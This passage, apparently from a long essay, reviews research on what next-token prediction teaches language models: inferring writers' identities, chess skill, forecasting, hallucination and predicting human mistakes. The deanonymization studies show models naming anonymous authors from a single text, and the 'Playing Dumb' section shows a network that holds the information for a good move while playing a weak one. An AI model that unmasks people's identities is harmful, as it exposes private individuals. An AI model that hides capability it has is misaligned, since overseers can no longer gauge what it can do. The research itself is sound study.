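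Of these results, Mazor and colleagues' theorem comes closest to proving what Yudkowsky claimed about hashes and factoring. It concerns log loss, holds on average, and involves a writer that is easy to run. But it proves only that such writers exist. It doesn't establish how much ordinary writing is like theirs, and doctors' reports and newspaper stories contain very few coded messages.

### Turning one ability into the other

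Sampling turns any next-token predictor into a text generator, but using a generator to predict text takes much more computation. Suppose we can only start the generator and read its output, and cannot give it a context. To predict how a particular text continues, we would have to run it repeatedly until an output happened to begin with the same words, then see what came next.

If the context is 20 tokens long and each token carries 3 bits, the generator produces that context about once in 2⁶⁰ runs. That many runs would take about 36 years at a billion a second. Each match gives only one example of the next token, and telling a probability of 70% from one of 50% would take dozens of matches.

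The calculation applies to a system that can produce the right texts but can't continue a text it is given. Such a system could write like a whole population of authors and still be useless for predicting any one of them. People don't have this limitation, because a person can read the first half of a page and continue it.

Producing text can also be harder than evaluating it. Naor's *Evaluation May Be Easier Than Generation* describes sources for which an efficient learner can find an evaluator, which computes the probability of a finished text, but not a generator, which produces texts. This result doesn't apply to a next-token predictor, because it can always write by sampling from its predictions.

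### Passing for real text

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky wrote that GPTs "are being trained to a much harder task than GANs" (generative adversarial networks), whose output only has to fool a judge. The hash example supports this when the generator chooses the whole text, because it can choose a passage first and then compute its hash, which satisfies even a judge that checks hashes.

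Christiano objected that if the GAN has to continue a given text in a way that looks human, its task is "just even harder" than next-token prediction. Suppose that the given text is a hash. The judge will accept only a passage that matches it, so the generator has to invert the hash. Log loss gives a next-token predictor partial credit, so the predictor can spread its probability evenly, lose 4 bits per character and do as well as any practical competitor.

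Yudkowsky's comparison therefore holds for a generator that can write any text, but not for one that has to continue someone else's, as a chatbot does whenever the user writes first. The difference disappears for a perfect predictor, whose samples match the source exactly.

Alvarez-Melis, Garg and Kalai proved in *Are GANs overkill for NLP?* that, for ordinary models, success at lowering log loss can be converted into success at fooling the judge, and vice versa. In their version for text, the judge sees a real context and one next token, either real or sampled from the model, and gives the token a suspicion score between 0 and 1. The judge's advantage, b, is its average score for the model's tokens minus its average score for the real ones.

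Anyone with such a judge can improve the model by multiplying its probability for each token by e^(−b × score), where b is the judge's advantage, and rescaling the results to add up to one. This makes suspicious tokens less likely and lowers the average log loss, measured with natural logarithms, by at least b²/2 per token. With an advantage of 0.2, the reduction is at least 0.02, or 0.029 bits per token, which comes to 29 bits over 1,000 tokens. Conversely, if a second model has a lower loss, and its probabilities are never too far from those of the first, comparing the two gives a judge that can detect the first model's output.

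Predicting a source well and producing output that passes for it can require different settings when the model is too simple to match the source. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues imagine describing the ages of everyone on Earth with a model that can only make all ages up to some maximum equally likely. Minimizing log loss sets the maximum at 119, the age of the oldest living person at the time, because any lower figure would give that person a probability of zero and the model an infinite loss. But then about 17% of the ages it produces are 100 or more, far more than in the real population, and any judge would notice. A lower maximum would fool the judge more often, even though it would leave out the oldest people.

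A low enough loss does guarantee that a model's texts are hard to spot. A result called Pinsker's inequality limits the gap between two sources:

TV ≤ √(KL/2)

KL is the model's total excess loss over a whole text, again in natural logarithms. TV is the largest advantage any judge could have. A judge with that advantage, shown real and generated texts equally often, is right with probability 1/2 + TV/2. If the total excess loss is 0.02, the best possible judge is right at most 55% of the time.

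But the excess in the formula is for the whole text, so small amounts per token add up. Greenblatt's altered model, which has a 1% chance at each step of starting to repeat endlessly, has an excess of only 0.01 per token. Over 1,000 tokens the excess is 10, and the formula's upper bound on TV is then above 2, which is too high to rule anything out. A judge could spot nearly every 1,000-token text from that model. The inequality also works in only one direction. A model that never produces one rare sentence could fool almost any judge, but its loss would be infinite the first time someone wrote that sentence.

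### Where there is no gap

Neither generating nor predicting fair coin flips requires memory. The best prediction gives each side a probability of one half. Its loss is 1 bit per flip, but its excess loss is zero, so a more intelligent predictor could not do better.

Predicting a text as well as possible can take far less work than writing it honestly. Suppose a laboratory spends a year building an instrument to record whether a certain radioactive atom decays within its half-life, the period in which its chance of decaying is exactly one half. The report will read "decayed" or "did not decay". A predictor needs only the definition of a half-life to give each outcome a probability of one half, and nothing in the text before the result could justify any other probabilities.

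Sampling that predictor would produce reports of such experiments with both outcomes in the right proportions, and a judge who had only the text could not tell them from real ones. But each report would have only a 50% chance of being right about its atom. The laboratory worked for a year to learn the actual outcome, whereas a predictor can minimize expected log loss and pass the judge's test without knowing facts that can't be predicted from the context.

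Giving every possible character the same probability can also be the best a limited predictor can do when a perfect one could do better. For example, if a text gives the hash of some random characters and then the characters themselves, a perfect predictor could use the hash to narrow down the characters, but a practical one can't. The practical predictor's loss is the same as it would be without the hash, so you can't tell from the loss alone whether it lacks information or computing power.

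## Whether models work out what a writer knows but does not say

When researchers have a fact that the writer knew but didn't state, they can give a model only the text, then ask it for the fact or look for the fact in the numbers inside the network. If Yudkowsky is right about what training rewards, models should identify such facts more often than chance, and better predictors should identify more of them.

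### Who is writing

In an online comment, someone complains about a "nasty intersection" on their way to work, where they always get stuck waiting for a hook turn. GPT-4 deduced that the writer came from Melbourne, because drivers there make that unusual manoeuvre. The example comes from *Beyond Memorization* (2023) by Staab, Vero and colleagues, who tested nine language models on real comments.

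"Beyond Memorization: Violating Privacy via Inference with Large Language Models" tested models on 520 Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments. For each profile, people wrote down whatever they could infer about eight facts, including the writer's age, occupation and place of birth. The test used the 1,066 answers they were at least quite certain of. GPT-4, which saw only the comments, matched 85.5% of these answers, including 86% of the locations, 78% of the ages, 72% of the occupations and 63% of the incomes. It also matched 98% of the answers for sex, but random guessing would match about half of those, whereas for location it had to name a place without a list of options. Larger models did better, with Meta's Llama 2 matching 51% of the answers with 7 billion parameters and 66% with 70 billion.

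The researchers' own answers were the answer key, so the study couldn't show a model doing better than people. The researchers also had more information than the models, because they could see which forum each comment came from and could use a search engine for the hardest cases. They needed the forum's name for 51 of the answers, and GPT-4 got many of those right from the comments alone. After software removed every place name it could detect, GPT-4 still gave the right location about 55% of the time, using clues such as regional slang.

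Identifying exactly who wrote a text goes well beyond inferring the writer's city and age. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could name the writer of a single text with no list of candidates, writing samples or web access. The largest test used 15,136 reviews that 3,342 researchers had written for ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2020. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names were ever public, so no model could have memorised them. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right person for 55% of the reviews. Claude Opus 5.5, released less than two months earlier, did so for 49%, and the open-weight model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for 5%. Picking names at random from the full list of reviewers would be right about once in 3,300 tries.

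Accuracy on other kinds of text varied greatly with how much the author had published. The comments and stories below all appeared after Fable 5.2's pretraining data ends.

| Texts | Share whose author Fable 5.2 named |
|---|---|
| Confidential ICML reviews | 55% |
| Reddit comments | 31% |
| Reddit comments by people with over 500 posts in that forum in a year | 69% |
| Reddit comments by people with no recent posts in that forum | 2% |
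| Stories by authors with over 10,000 ratings on the book site Goodreads | 100% |
| Stories by authors with no Goodreads profile | 4% |

Desai and colleagues also asked the models to rate how familiar a person was, from 0 to 3, given only the name. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 76% of the reviews by people it rated 3 and none of those by people it rated 0. Yudkowsky's argument about exactly who is talking also depends on familiarity with the writer, since a predictor can only learn a person's habits from that person's other writing.

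Some of this skill is knowing who works on what. To measure that part, the researchers gave Opus 5.5 five keywords about each of 34 recent papers and asked it to name two people who worked on the problem. It named one of the paper's authors 12% of the time. It did so 53% of the time when given the title and abstract, and 76% of the time when given the full text and asked who wrote it.

Each clue in a text can be weak on its own. In one signed review for a scientific journal, the reviewer said they were mainly a wellbeing researcher, took a specialist's view of whether economic growth makes people happier in the long run, and used British spelling with faintly non-native grammar. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer correctly, with a stated confidence of 27%. If about 1,000 people study that subject, the topic supplies 23 of the 33 bits needed to pick out one person from eight billion, and the spelling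 and grammar supply a few more.

These results don't yet show that a model uses such knowledge to predict text. The models in the study had gone through post-training, read the whole text before answering, and could reason first. In pretraining, a model has to use the writer's identity before it has seen the whole text, with one pass through its layers for each token. For Reddit accounts that Fable 5.2 knew very well, extra reasoning barely changed accuracy (88% at the lowest setting and 89% at the highest). For accounts it knew only a little, accuracy rose from 8% to 38%. So a model can probably make inferences about well-known writers as it predicts, but many inferences about obscure writers may come too late to help.

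Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025), in *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification*, used a model's predictions to decide which of several people wrote a disputed text. They first had a model rewrite the text in a neutral style. Then, for each candidate, they showed a pretrained model a sample of that person's writing, a neutral version of the sample, and the neutral version of the disputed text, and measured the probability it gave to the disputed text's original wording. They chose the candidate whose sample led to the highest probability.

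The method works only if knowing who is writing lowers a model's loss. On three collections of fiction, larger models were better at identifying an author from the same page of writing. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters picked the right author 44%, 52% and 72% of the time, and one with 8 billion scored 71%, 70% and 89%. The best rival system, which its developers had trained specially to recognise authors, scored 57%, 63% and 76%. On company emails, all the Llama and Gemma models scored between 21% and 24%, and the larger ones did no better. The researchers suspect the email collection is too messy, with faulty messages and uneven lists of candidates.

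A model can also learn one author's habits from that author's books alone. Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, trained a separate small model on each of eight authors, and each model predicted new text by its own author better than text by the others. The same method supported the view that Ruth Plumly Thompson wrote the fifteenth *Oz* book, which first appeared under L. Frank Baum's name.

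Recognising a writer and writing like one seem to draw on the same knowledge. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 the usernames of 565 Reddit accounts, had it write two comments in the style of each, and then asked it who had written them. It named the intended person from at least one imitation for 45% of the accounts that it knew and had recognised from real comments, and for none of the accounts that it neither knew nor had recognised. The same model wrote and judged the imitations, so they might not fool a human reader.

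Other studies let the model look things up. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. They removed the links and other direct identifiers from summaries of the users' posts, then had AI agents search the web for the person behind each one. The agents found 226 of them and named the wrong person for 25, at a cost of one to four dollars per profile. People who publicly link to their real names are easier to find than those who are trying to hide. In a separate test of matching accounts to LinkedIn profiles, the system matched 45% of the accounts when tuned so that 99% of its matches were right, while an older technique that didn't use language models matched 0.1%.

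Lermen and colleagues think the models used the same clues that a skilled investigator would notice, and that what has changed is the cost. That may be true of an agent with a search engine, which can check a guess much as a detective would. It is less plausible for a model that named the author of more than half of 15,000 unsigned reviews from memory. A senior researcher might recognise a few dozen colleagues by their style, but probably not well over a thousand.

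### Ratings inferred from chess moves

Chess gives a cleaner test than ordinary language, where nobody can list everything a model has read about a person. In chess, the training text can be nothing but moves. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two small networks on 16 million games that people had played online. Each game was a string such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and the networks learned to predict the next character. They received no rules and no information about the players.

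Chess sites give each player an Elo rating, which rises with wins and falls with losses. The rating is a hidden fact here, since it affects what a player does but never appears in the string. Karvonen recorded the numbers inside the network between moves 25 and 35 and trained a linear probe on them. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of these numbers, much like the regressions Shai and colleagues used to find belief states.

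The probe first estimated White's exact rating, with an average error of 150 points, compared with 215 for a probe on an untrained network. Most of the games were between players rated 1550 to 1900, so even a crude guess was usually close. Karvonen then simplified the task to separating players rated below 1550 from those above 2050, and the probe got 90.5% right. The probe on the untrained network got 69.3%, because even a network with random weights preserves some information about the moves. Training on next-character prediction therefore added 21 percentage points.

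A probe can find information that a network never uses, so Karvonen also changed the network's internal numbers. He averaged them over 2,000 games by strong players, subtracted their average over 2,000 games by weak players, and added the difference to the network's internal numbers while it played. Subtracting the difference instead should make the network play worse. The opponent was the chess engine Stockfish at its weakest setting.

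| Starting position | Wins, network unchanged | Wins, skill added | Wins, skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

The network uses its estimate of skill when it chooses moves. To explain the gain after 20 random moves, Karvonen suggests that the network treats a game that opens with nonsense as one between weak players, so it continues the game as weak players would. It won only 17% of those games when it could have won 43%, because it was predicting somebody worse than itself. As with Yudkowsky's actress, a hidden fact about the character determines how much ability is shown.

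Chess players' skill shows in nearly every move, so it is one of the easiest hidden facts to infer. The result shows that log loss can teach a network to estimate something nobody wrote down, but it provides little evidence about whether a network can infer facts that leave only one or two traces in a text.

### What the writer had seen

Guessing a scientist's results from the rest of the paper is the same kind of problem as guessing the patient's ammonia level. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*. They took abstracts of published neuroscience papers and produced a second version of each with different but plausible findings. Experts had to say which version was real. Each model's answer was the version it gave the higher probability.

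The models were right 81% of the time on average, compared with 63% for the 171 experts and 50% for guessing. Base models did better than the same models trained to chat, so the ability came from pretraining. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and none of them could look anything up.

Measured in bits, the models left most of the uncertainty unresolved. A forecaster who is right 81% of the time, and always states that degree of confidence, has an average loss of 0.70 bits on a two-way choice. One who is right 63% of the time has a loss of 0.95 bits, and one who gives each option a 50% chance has a loss of 1 bit. The test also includes the true result as one of two options. A model that had to write the results section would have to think of the finding and weigh it against everything else that might have happened.

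News stories allow a stricter check, because the answer to a question about next month can't be in the training text. The usual measure is the Brier score, the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, averaged over many questions. Lower is better, and someone who gives 70% to an event that then happens scores 0.09 on it. According to *AI forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say*, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored 0.101 in October 2025, better than the typical member of the public. Superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, scored 0.081. Forecasters would get roughly those scores if they always gave the actual outcome a probability of 68% and 72%, respectively.

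By July 2026 the gap had closed on at least one measure. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically level with superforecasters. On questions from prediction markets, which are often about one-off events, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment that gets less reliable every month.

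Contests where people and machines answer the same questions at the same time had similar results. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a seasonal tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, with about fifty questions on matters such as elections and wars. People took the first two places and an AI from the company Preseen came third, which Scott Alexander calls a statistical dead heat, given how much luck such contests involve. In the spring 2026 tournament, a simpler bot built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a news search came 33rd among 1,130 people, and also 33rd among the 54 who answered most of the questions.

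All of these scores come from text predictors that had help. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, discards what is old or irrelevant, and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then reads their reasoning and chooses the final number. ForecastBench lets entrants use tools, extra training and combinations of models. A base model that reaches the second paragraph of a news story has none of this help and makes its prediction in a single pass. The forecasting results show that systems built on language models can judge which events are likely about as well as the best people, but the neuroscience test is better evidence of how much of that ability comes from pretraining.

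### People and models guessing the next word

Working out what a writer leaves unsaid is only part of predicting text, so it is also useful to compare people and models on the whole task. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people play a version of Shannon's game with tokens instead of letters. The players guessed each token in random passages from the web and saw the right one after each guess. They were right on 29% of 18,530 guesses. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same kind of text, and a much smaller model, with 125 million parameters, beat every player.

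Practice made little difference. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and their accuracy was between 26% and 32%. Unfamiliar tokens may account for some of the gap. People came considerably closer to the models on tokens that were whole words, which made up about 62% of the total. Shlegeris and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Goldstein and colleagues, in which the combined guesses of 50 people at the words of a podcast were right 28% of the time, compared with 36% for GPT-2.

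Measuring people's log loss is harder, since nobody can state 50,000 probabilities for each word. Shlegeris and colleagues showed another 54 people a passage and two possible next tokens, the real one and one suggested by a small GPT-2 model. The players chose one of eleven probabilities, from 1% to 99%, that the first token was the real one. The researchers used many such choices to estimate the probability people gave to the real token. People did worse than GPT-2 models, including the smallest. But some players found the scoring confusing, and part of the gap exists because people are bad at putting numbers on their beliefs.

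The same people could write a far more coherent page than GPT-2. Part of the researchers' explanation is that prediction also rewards knowing facts that don't make a text more coherent, such as how often a certain surname follows a certain first name. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that models may predict better than people because they can store more general knowledge, and that a model can do so and still be poor at planning.

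One objection is that clicking on guesses measures the wrong kind of prediction. Readers seem to anticipate words automatically, and they may do this better than they can name the next word when asked. Reading speed gives some evidence of this automatic prediction. People slow down at words that the preceding text makes unlikely, so researchers can test how well a model's log loss on each word, which they call surprisal, predicts the time readers spend on it.

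In *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit to Human Reading Times?*, Oh and Schuler (2023) found that the larger models they compared predicted text better but matched reading times worse. Fewer words have high surprisal for larger models. Suppose an article mentions a minor politician whose name appeared a thousand times in a large model's training text. The surname's surprisal might be 3 bits for the model, while a reader who has never heard of the politician slows down as if it were 12 bits. In a follow-up, Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024) traced the effect largely to rare words, which models with more parameters and more training text predict much better than readers do.

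The result partly answers the objection, since people's expectations look like those of a weaker predictor even when they aren't guessing deliberately. It also bears on whether a model becomes more like people as it gets better at predicting them. On this measure, as models grew beyond a fairly small size, they became less like the people reading the text, though they got better at predicting the people who wrote it.

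### When the text does not hold the answer

Some hidden facts leave no trace for any reader to find. *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* measures how much of a speaker's meaning this affects. The measure splits a listener's doubt about the meaning into two parts:

H(M | U) = H(M | U, S) + I(M; S | U)

M is what the speaker means, U is the sentence, and S is the situation, including the earlier conversation. On the left is the doubt, in bits, that remains for someone who has only the sentence. The first term on the right is the doubt of a listener who was there, which is usually small because people mostly understand each other. The last term is what being there adds. From this follows a limit on the probability p of recovering the meaning from the sentence alone:

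p ≤ 1 − (H(M | U) − H₂(p)) / log₂(K − 1)

K is the number of possible meanings, and H₂(p) is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether an event with probability p occurs. The limit holds for any model, regardless of its size or how much text it has learned from.

In Mandarin, speakers often leave out a pronoun that the situation makes clear. After dinner, someone can ask a friend "have chewing gum?" without saying "you". A pronoun was missing from 20% of about 905,000 lines of Chinese television subtitles, and the task was to choose which of twelve pronouns the speaker meant. The formula gives a maximum accuracy of about 93%, which corresponds to roughly 0.6 bits of remaining uncertainty per line. A simple rule scored 85% by repeating the pronoun when it was there and answering "I" when it wasn't. Six models with up to 14 billion parameters, including three that had also learned from images,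 barely beat this rule.

If the rule always reads stated pronouns correctly, it gets about a quarter of the missing pronouns right, and the ceiling is about two-thirds. So the models may have missed some clues in the lines that larger models might find. But about a third of the missing pronouns would still be impossible to work out without the rest of the scene.

This ceiling applies to a single line read by itself. It would be higher for a model given the whole script, which shows who is talking to whom. Similarly, each additional page of an unsigned review makes its author easier to identify.

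How far a model could surpass the best human predictors depends on how much evidence the available text holds, and for news events nobody knows how much that is. In August 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* asked whether people are already close to the limit of what anyone could predict. If they are, AI forecasters will level off at about the human level or slightly above it. In one example, prediction markets for cinema takings were only 6% better than a simple formula based on the number of screens and Google search volume. In the comments on an earlier Astral Codex Ten post, a reader argued that chaos and missing information limit machines as much as people. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, agreed that there must be a limit, but pointed out that six-day weather forecasts have improved greatly since 1990. He said it was unclear whether the limit was close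 to today's best forecasts or very far beyond them.

When the text gives no evidence about what comes next, the best prediction spreads probability over the possible answers. Suppose the next words in a biography are the birthday of someone the model has never come across. If all 365 dates are equally likely, the model gets the lowest possible average loss, 8.5 bits, by giving each date the same probability.

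When a model writes a sentence giving a birthday it doesn't know, sampling picks one date, which is right about once in 365 tries, and the sentence reads exactly like one about a birthday the model knows. The model is also unlikely to write that the date is unknown, because biographies nearly always give a date after "was born on". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that some errors of this kind follow from good prediction. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a base model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. They also argue that post-training often fails to stop the guessing, because most tests give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess can only raise the score.

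A predictor can therefore be an unreliable source even when its probabilities are exactly right. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that would treat most text as a record of what somebody claimed and estimate separately whether the claim is true.

Current models can report some of this uncertainty when asked. Desai and colleagues had five models name the author of each text and state their confidence. When Fable 5.2 put its confidence at 25% or more, it was right 87% of the time. It named the wrong person with at least 80% confidence on only 0.3% of texts. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so on 5.1% of texts, and it stated the highest average confidence of the five models although it identified the fewest authors.

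## Whether models anticipate writers' mistakes

A chess network predicts moves better if it estimates the player's rating, because weak and strong players go wrong in different places. Other writers also make predictable mistakes, and a model that predicts them has a lower loss than one that always predicts the right answer. But a model can make the same mistake as the writer without anticipating that the writer would make it.

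The pupil who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger answers 74 − 29 with 55 instead of 45. A model might predict 55 because it has worked out the pupil's rule, or because it can't subtract correctly itself. It might predict a wrong number, possibly 55, because the page already contains mistakes and such pages usually contain more. Or it might predict 45 regardless of who is writing. A single prediction of 55 doesn't show why the model made it, but testing the model in other contexts can.

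| What the model does | After this pupil's answers | After a careful pupil's answers | After mistakes of another kind | When asked for the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foresees the mistake | 55 | 45 | usually 45 | 45 |
| Shares the weakness | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Copies the page's carelessness | some wrong number | 45 | some wrong number | 45 |
| Corrects the mistake | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |

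A model that anticipates the writer's mistakes has the lowest loss. A model that only copies the writer's carelessness gets part of the same reduction, because careless pages contain more mistakes. A model that always predicts the correct text has its highest loss where the writer goes wrong. Real models can mix all four behaviors, even on one page.

### Predicting human chess moves

In chess, engines can measure how bad a move is and ratings measure how strong the players are, so researchers can check predictions of mistakes directly. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young et al., 2020) introduced Maia, a network that predicts the move a person will play. Maia has nine versions, one for each rating band from 1100 to 1900, each trained on 12 million online games between players in that band. The test used about 500,000 positions per band and left out opening moves, which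 many players know by heart, and moves by players with less than 30 seconds on the clock.

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* compared Maia, a chess model trained to predict human moves, with weakened versions of two engines. Stockfish, which searches ahead through possible moves, was limited in how far it could look. Leela learned by playing against itself, and its weaker versions came from earlier in its training. Stockfish matched the human move 33% to 41% of the time, and its strongest versions were generally the best at predicting even weak players. The best Leela version reached 46%. Maia's accuracy ranged from 46%, when the version trained on 1900-rated players predicted players rated 1100, to 52.9%. Each Maia version was most accurate for players close to the rating it had trained on, a pattern neither engine showed.

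A weakened engine makes different mistakes than people of the same strength do. So a model can match a writer's overall skill and still fail to predict that writer.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also sorted the human moves by quality. All the models matched good moves more often than bad ones, but Maia's match rate was almost always higher than Leela's, including on blunders, defined as moves that lower the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) checked Maia's moves for known human habits, such as following rules of thumb taught in chess clubs, and found most of those it looked for. It did not find a reluctance to move pieces backwards, at least in comparison with Leela.

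Later models have improved on these results. *Maia-2* (2024) replaced the nine separate networks with a single one that takes the players' ratings as an input. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) presented Maia-3 and compared several predictors on 884,049 positions from online games.

| Predictor | Human moves matched |
|---|---|
| Maia, using the version nearest the player's rating | 51.6% |
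| Maia-2 | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5, a general language model | 53.7% |
| Allie, trained on human games as if they were text | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 57.1% |

GPT-3.5 had an advantage over the first two models because it could use the earlier moves of the game, while they saw only the current position. Still, GPT-3.5 was trained mainly on ordinary text, and it predicted amateur chess players' moves better than the two networks designed to do so.

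It is hard to know how far accuracy could rise above 57%. If 60% of players castle in some position and 40% advance a pawn, a perfect predictor that has to name one move will be right 60% of the time. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) criticises accuracy as a measure because it ignores this natural variety in people's decisions. Log loss doesn't have this problem, because a predictor scores best by giving the two moves probabilities of 60% and 40%.

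Predicting the very best chess players seems to take strength at chess, because a predictor has to find what these players find by calculating. In *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) used Maia-3 to propose 16 likely moves and Stockfish to evaluate them, then trained a small network to adjust Maia-3's probabilities using the evaluations. This reduced log loss by 22% for players rated above 3000, 12% for those between 2900 and 3000, and 4% for those between 2800 and 2900. The reduction was largest, at 41%, where the move Maia-3 rated most likely had a tactical flaw that the player avoided.

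Below 2800 the gain was under 1%, but Stockfish had evaluated only the slower games in that range, a small share of the total, so the result doesn't show that engine analysis is useless for predicting weaker players. Better evidence comes from the original Maia, whose predictions of players rated 1100 to 1900 became 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate when it searched ahead before choosing. Predicting these players requires knowing which threats they overlook, and searching ahead makes a model more likely to account for those threats.

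### Blundering with the right information

A network that blunders like a weak player may be unable to find the better move, or it may have the information and not use it. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) tested which is true of Maia-2 in *Playing Dumb*. They collected more than a million positions where Maia-2 blunders when set to a low rating and picks the best move when set to a high one. The board and the network's parameters are the same in both cases.

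They chose 172 chess concepts that a program can check on the board, such as whether a certain piece is under threat, and trained linear probes to detect them from the numbers inside the network. The probes were right about 96% of the time, and their accuracy varied by only about half a percentage point across the 11 rating settings, so the network held nearly as much of this information at low settings as at high ones.

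To test whether the network could use this information, Jiao and colleagues also retrained its last layer, which converts the internal numbers into moves and contains about 8% of the parameters, while keeping the earlier layers fixed. At the lowest ratings, the share of positions where the network chose the best move rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. When they retrained the layer using only the internal numbers from the highest rating setting, the share at the lowest ratings still reached 80.0%. In a second test, they amplified internal signals linked to the relevant concept without retraining the move predictor. That raised the share to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% when they amplified randomly chosen signals.

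So the information needed for the good move was usually present while the network was predicting the bad one. This fits Yudkowsky's analogy of an actress who knows better than the character she plays. Another possible explanation is that one network serves all 11 settings and would gain little from working out the threats on the board separately for each.

The recovery was less general than the 82.8% figure might suggest. Jiao and colleagues trained a separate last layer for each of 71 concepts, and these layers mostly did worse than the original on positions involving other concepts. The recovery therefore depended, in effect, on knowing in advance which concept a position involved. The concepts also describe the current board, so the experiment doesn't show that the low settings preserve longer plans.

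### One player's mistakes

Yudkowsky's argument is about predicting a particular person, whereas Maia predicts players at a given rating in general. In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020) took a copy of Maia for each of 400 players and trained it further on that player's games. On average, these personal models matched 4 to 5 percentage points more of the player's moves than the best general version.

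The improvement depended on how many of the player's games were available. With 1,000 games, the personal model was worse than the general one, at 49.7% against 52.7%. With 5,000 it was better, at 55.0% against 53.2%, and with 40,000 it reached 58.0% against 52.8%. The personal models were also better at every level of move quality, from the best moves to serious blunders.

McIlroy-Young and colleagues then tried to identify players from their moves. They took 100 games by one of the 400 players, ran all the personal models on them, and guessed that the player was the one whose model predicted the most moves. This was right 98.3% of the time, and 98.9% of the time when they used only the player's blunders. People's bad moves are therefore at least as distinctive as their good ones, which suggests that many of the bad moves must have causes that recur from game to game.

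The right model can win the comparison while missing many individual mistakes, because a small edge adds up over 100 games. So this result doesn't show that the models predicted most of the blunders.

Later methods need far less data. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) describes Maia4All, which Carlson says can fit a player from only about 20 games. It first learns how a set of prototype players behave, using around 2,500 games for each, and then represents a new player by matching them to the prototypes. Similarly, an experienced teacher can recognise a familiar kind of mistake after seeing a new pupil make it a few times.

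### Playing better than the training games

A program that draws its moves from a perfect predictor's probabilities wins only as often as the people it predicts. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved a version of this for a model trained on a mixture of experts. Because the model's probabilities are an average of the experts', its average score can't be higher than the best expert's.

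But the program can adjust those probabilities before it draws a move, using a setting called temperature. Lowering the temperature makes likely moves likelier and unlikely ones rarer, and near zero the program always plays the move with the highest probability. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a majority vote among the players in the training data.

Whether choosing the most popular move helps depends on how players' mistakes are distributed. Suppose 100 players face a position with one good move, and 40 find it while the other 60 split evenly among six bad moves. A program that always plays the most popular move finds the good move every time, while a typical player finds it only 40% of the time. In another position, 30 players find the good move, 45 make the same tempting but bad capture, and 25 choose various other moves, so the program always plays the capture.

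| Position | Players who find the good move | Most common mistake | Good move when drawing from the probabilities | Good move when playing the likeliest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered mistakes | 40% | 10% | 40% | 100% |
| A shared mistake | 30% | 45% | 30% | 0% |

In a game with eight positions where the players' mistakes are scattered and two where they are shared, the players find the good move 38% of the time and the vote picks it 80% of the time. In the two positions with shared mistakes, the vote picks the tempting capture both times, which is worse than the players did.

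To test this on real games, Zhang and colleagues trained three models on chess games by people rated no higher than 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The models were given only the text of the games, without ratings or a board. With the temperature close to zero, the first two played at a rating of around 1500, well above everyone they had learned from. For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature from its normal value raised the share of moves that were Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. Most of the benefit came from large improvements in a small number of positions, as you would expect if the low temperature mainly removed occasional blunders.

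The model trained on players up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player is roughly a 1500-rated player with scattered mistakes added, but that the same is not true of a 1500-rated player compared with a 2000-rated one. They support this with the finding that people's moves in common positions varied less when the data included the stronger players. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from three datasets and leaves out most of the middle of the game, because positions there hardly ever repeat.

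The temperature changes what the program writes but not what the model has learned. The model still gives blunders their usual probability, so it keeps its low loss as a predictor, while the program plays better than the writers. Zhang and colleagues caution that this improvement comes from removing errors and is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond any human expert. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls the effect skill denoising and lists skill selection and skill generalisation as separate ways a model can surpass its sources.

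### Bugs in computer code

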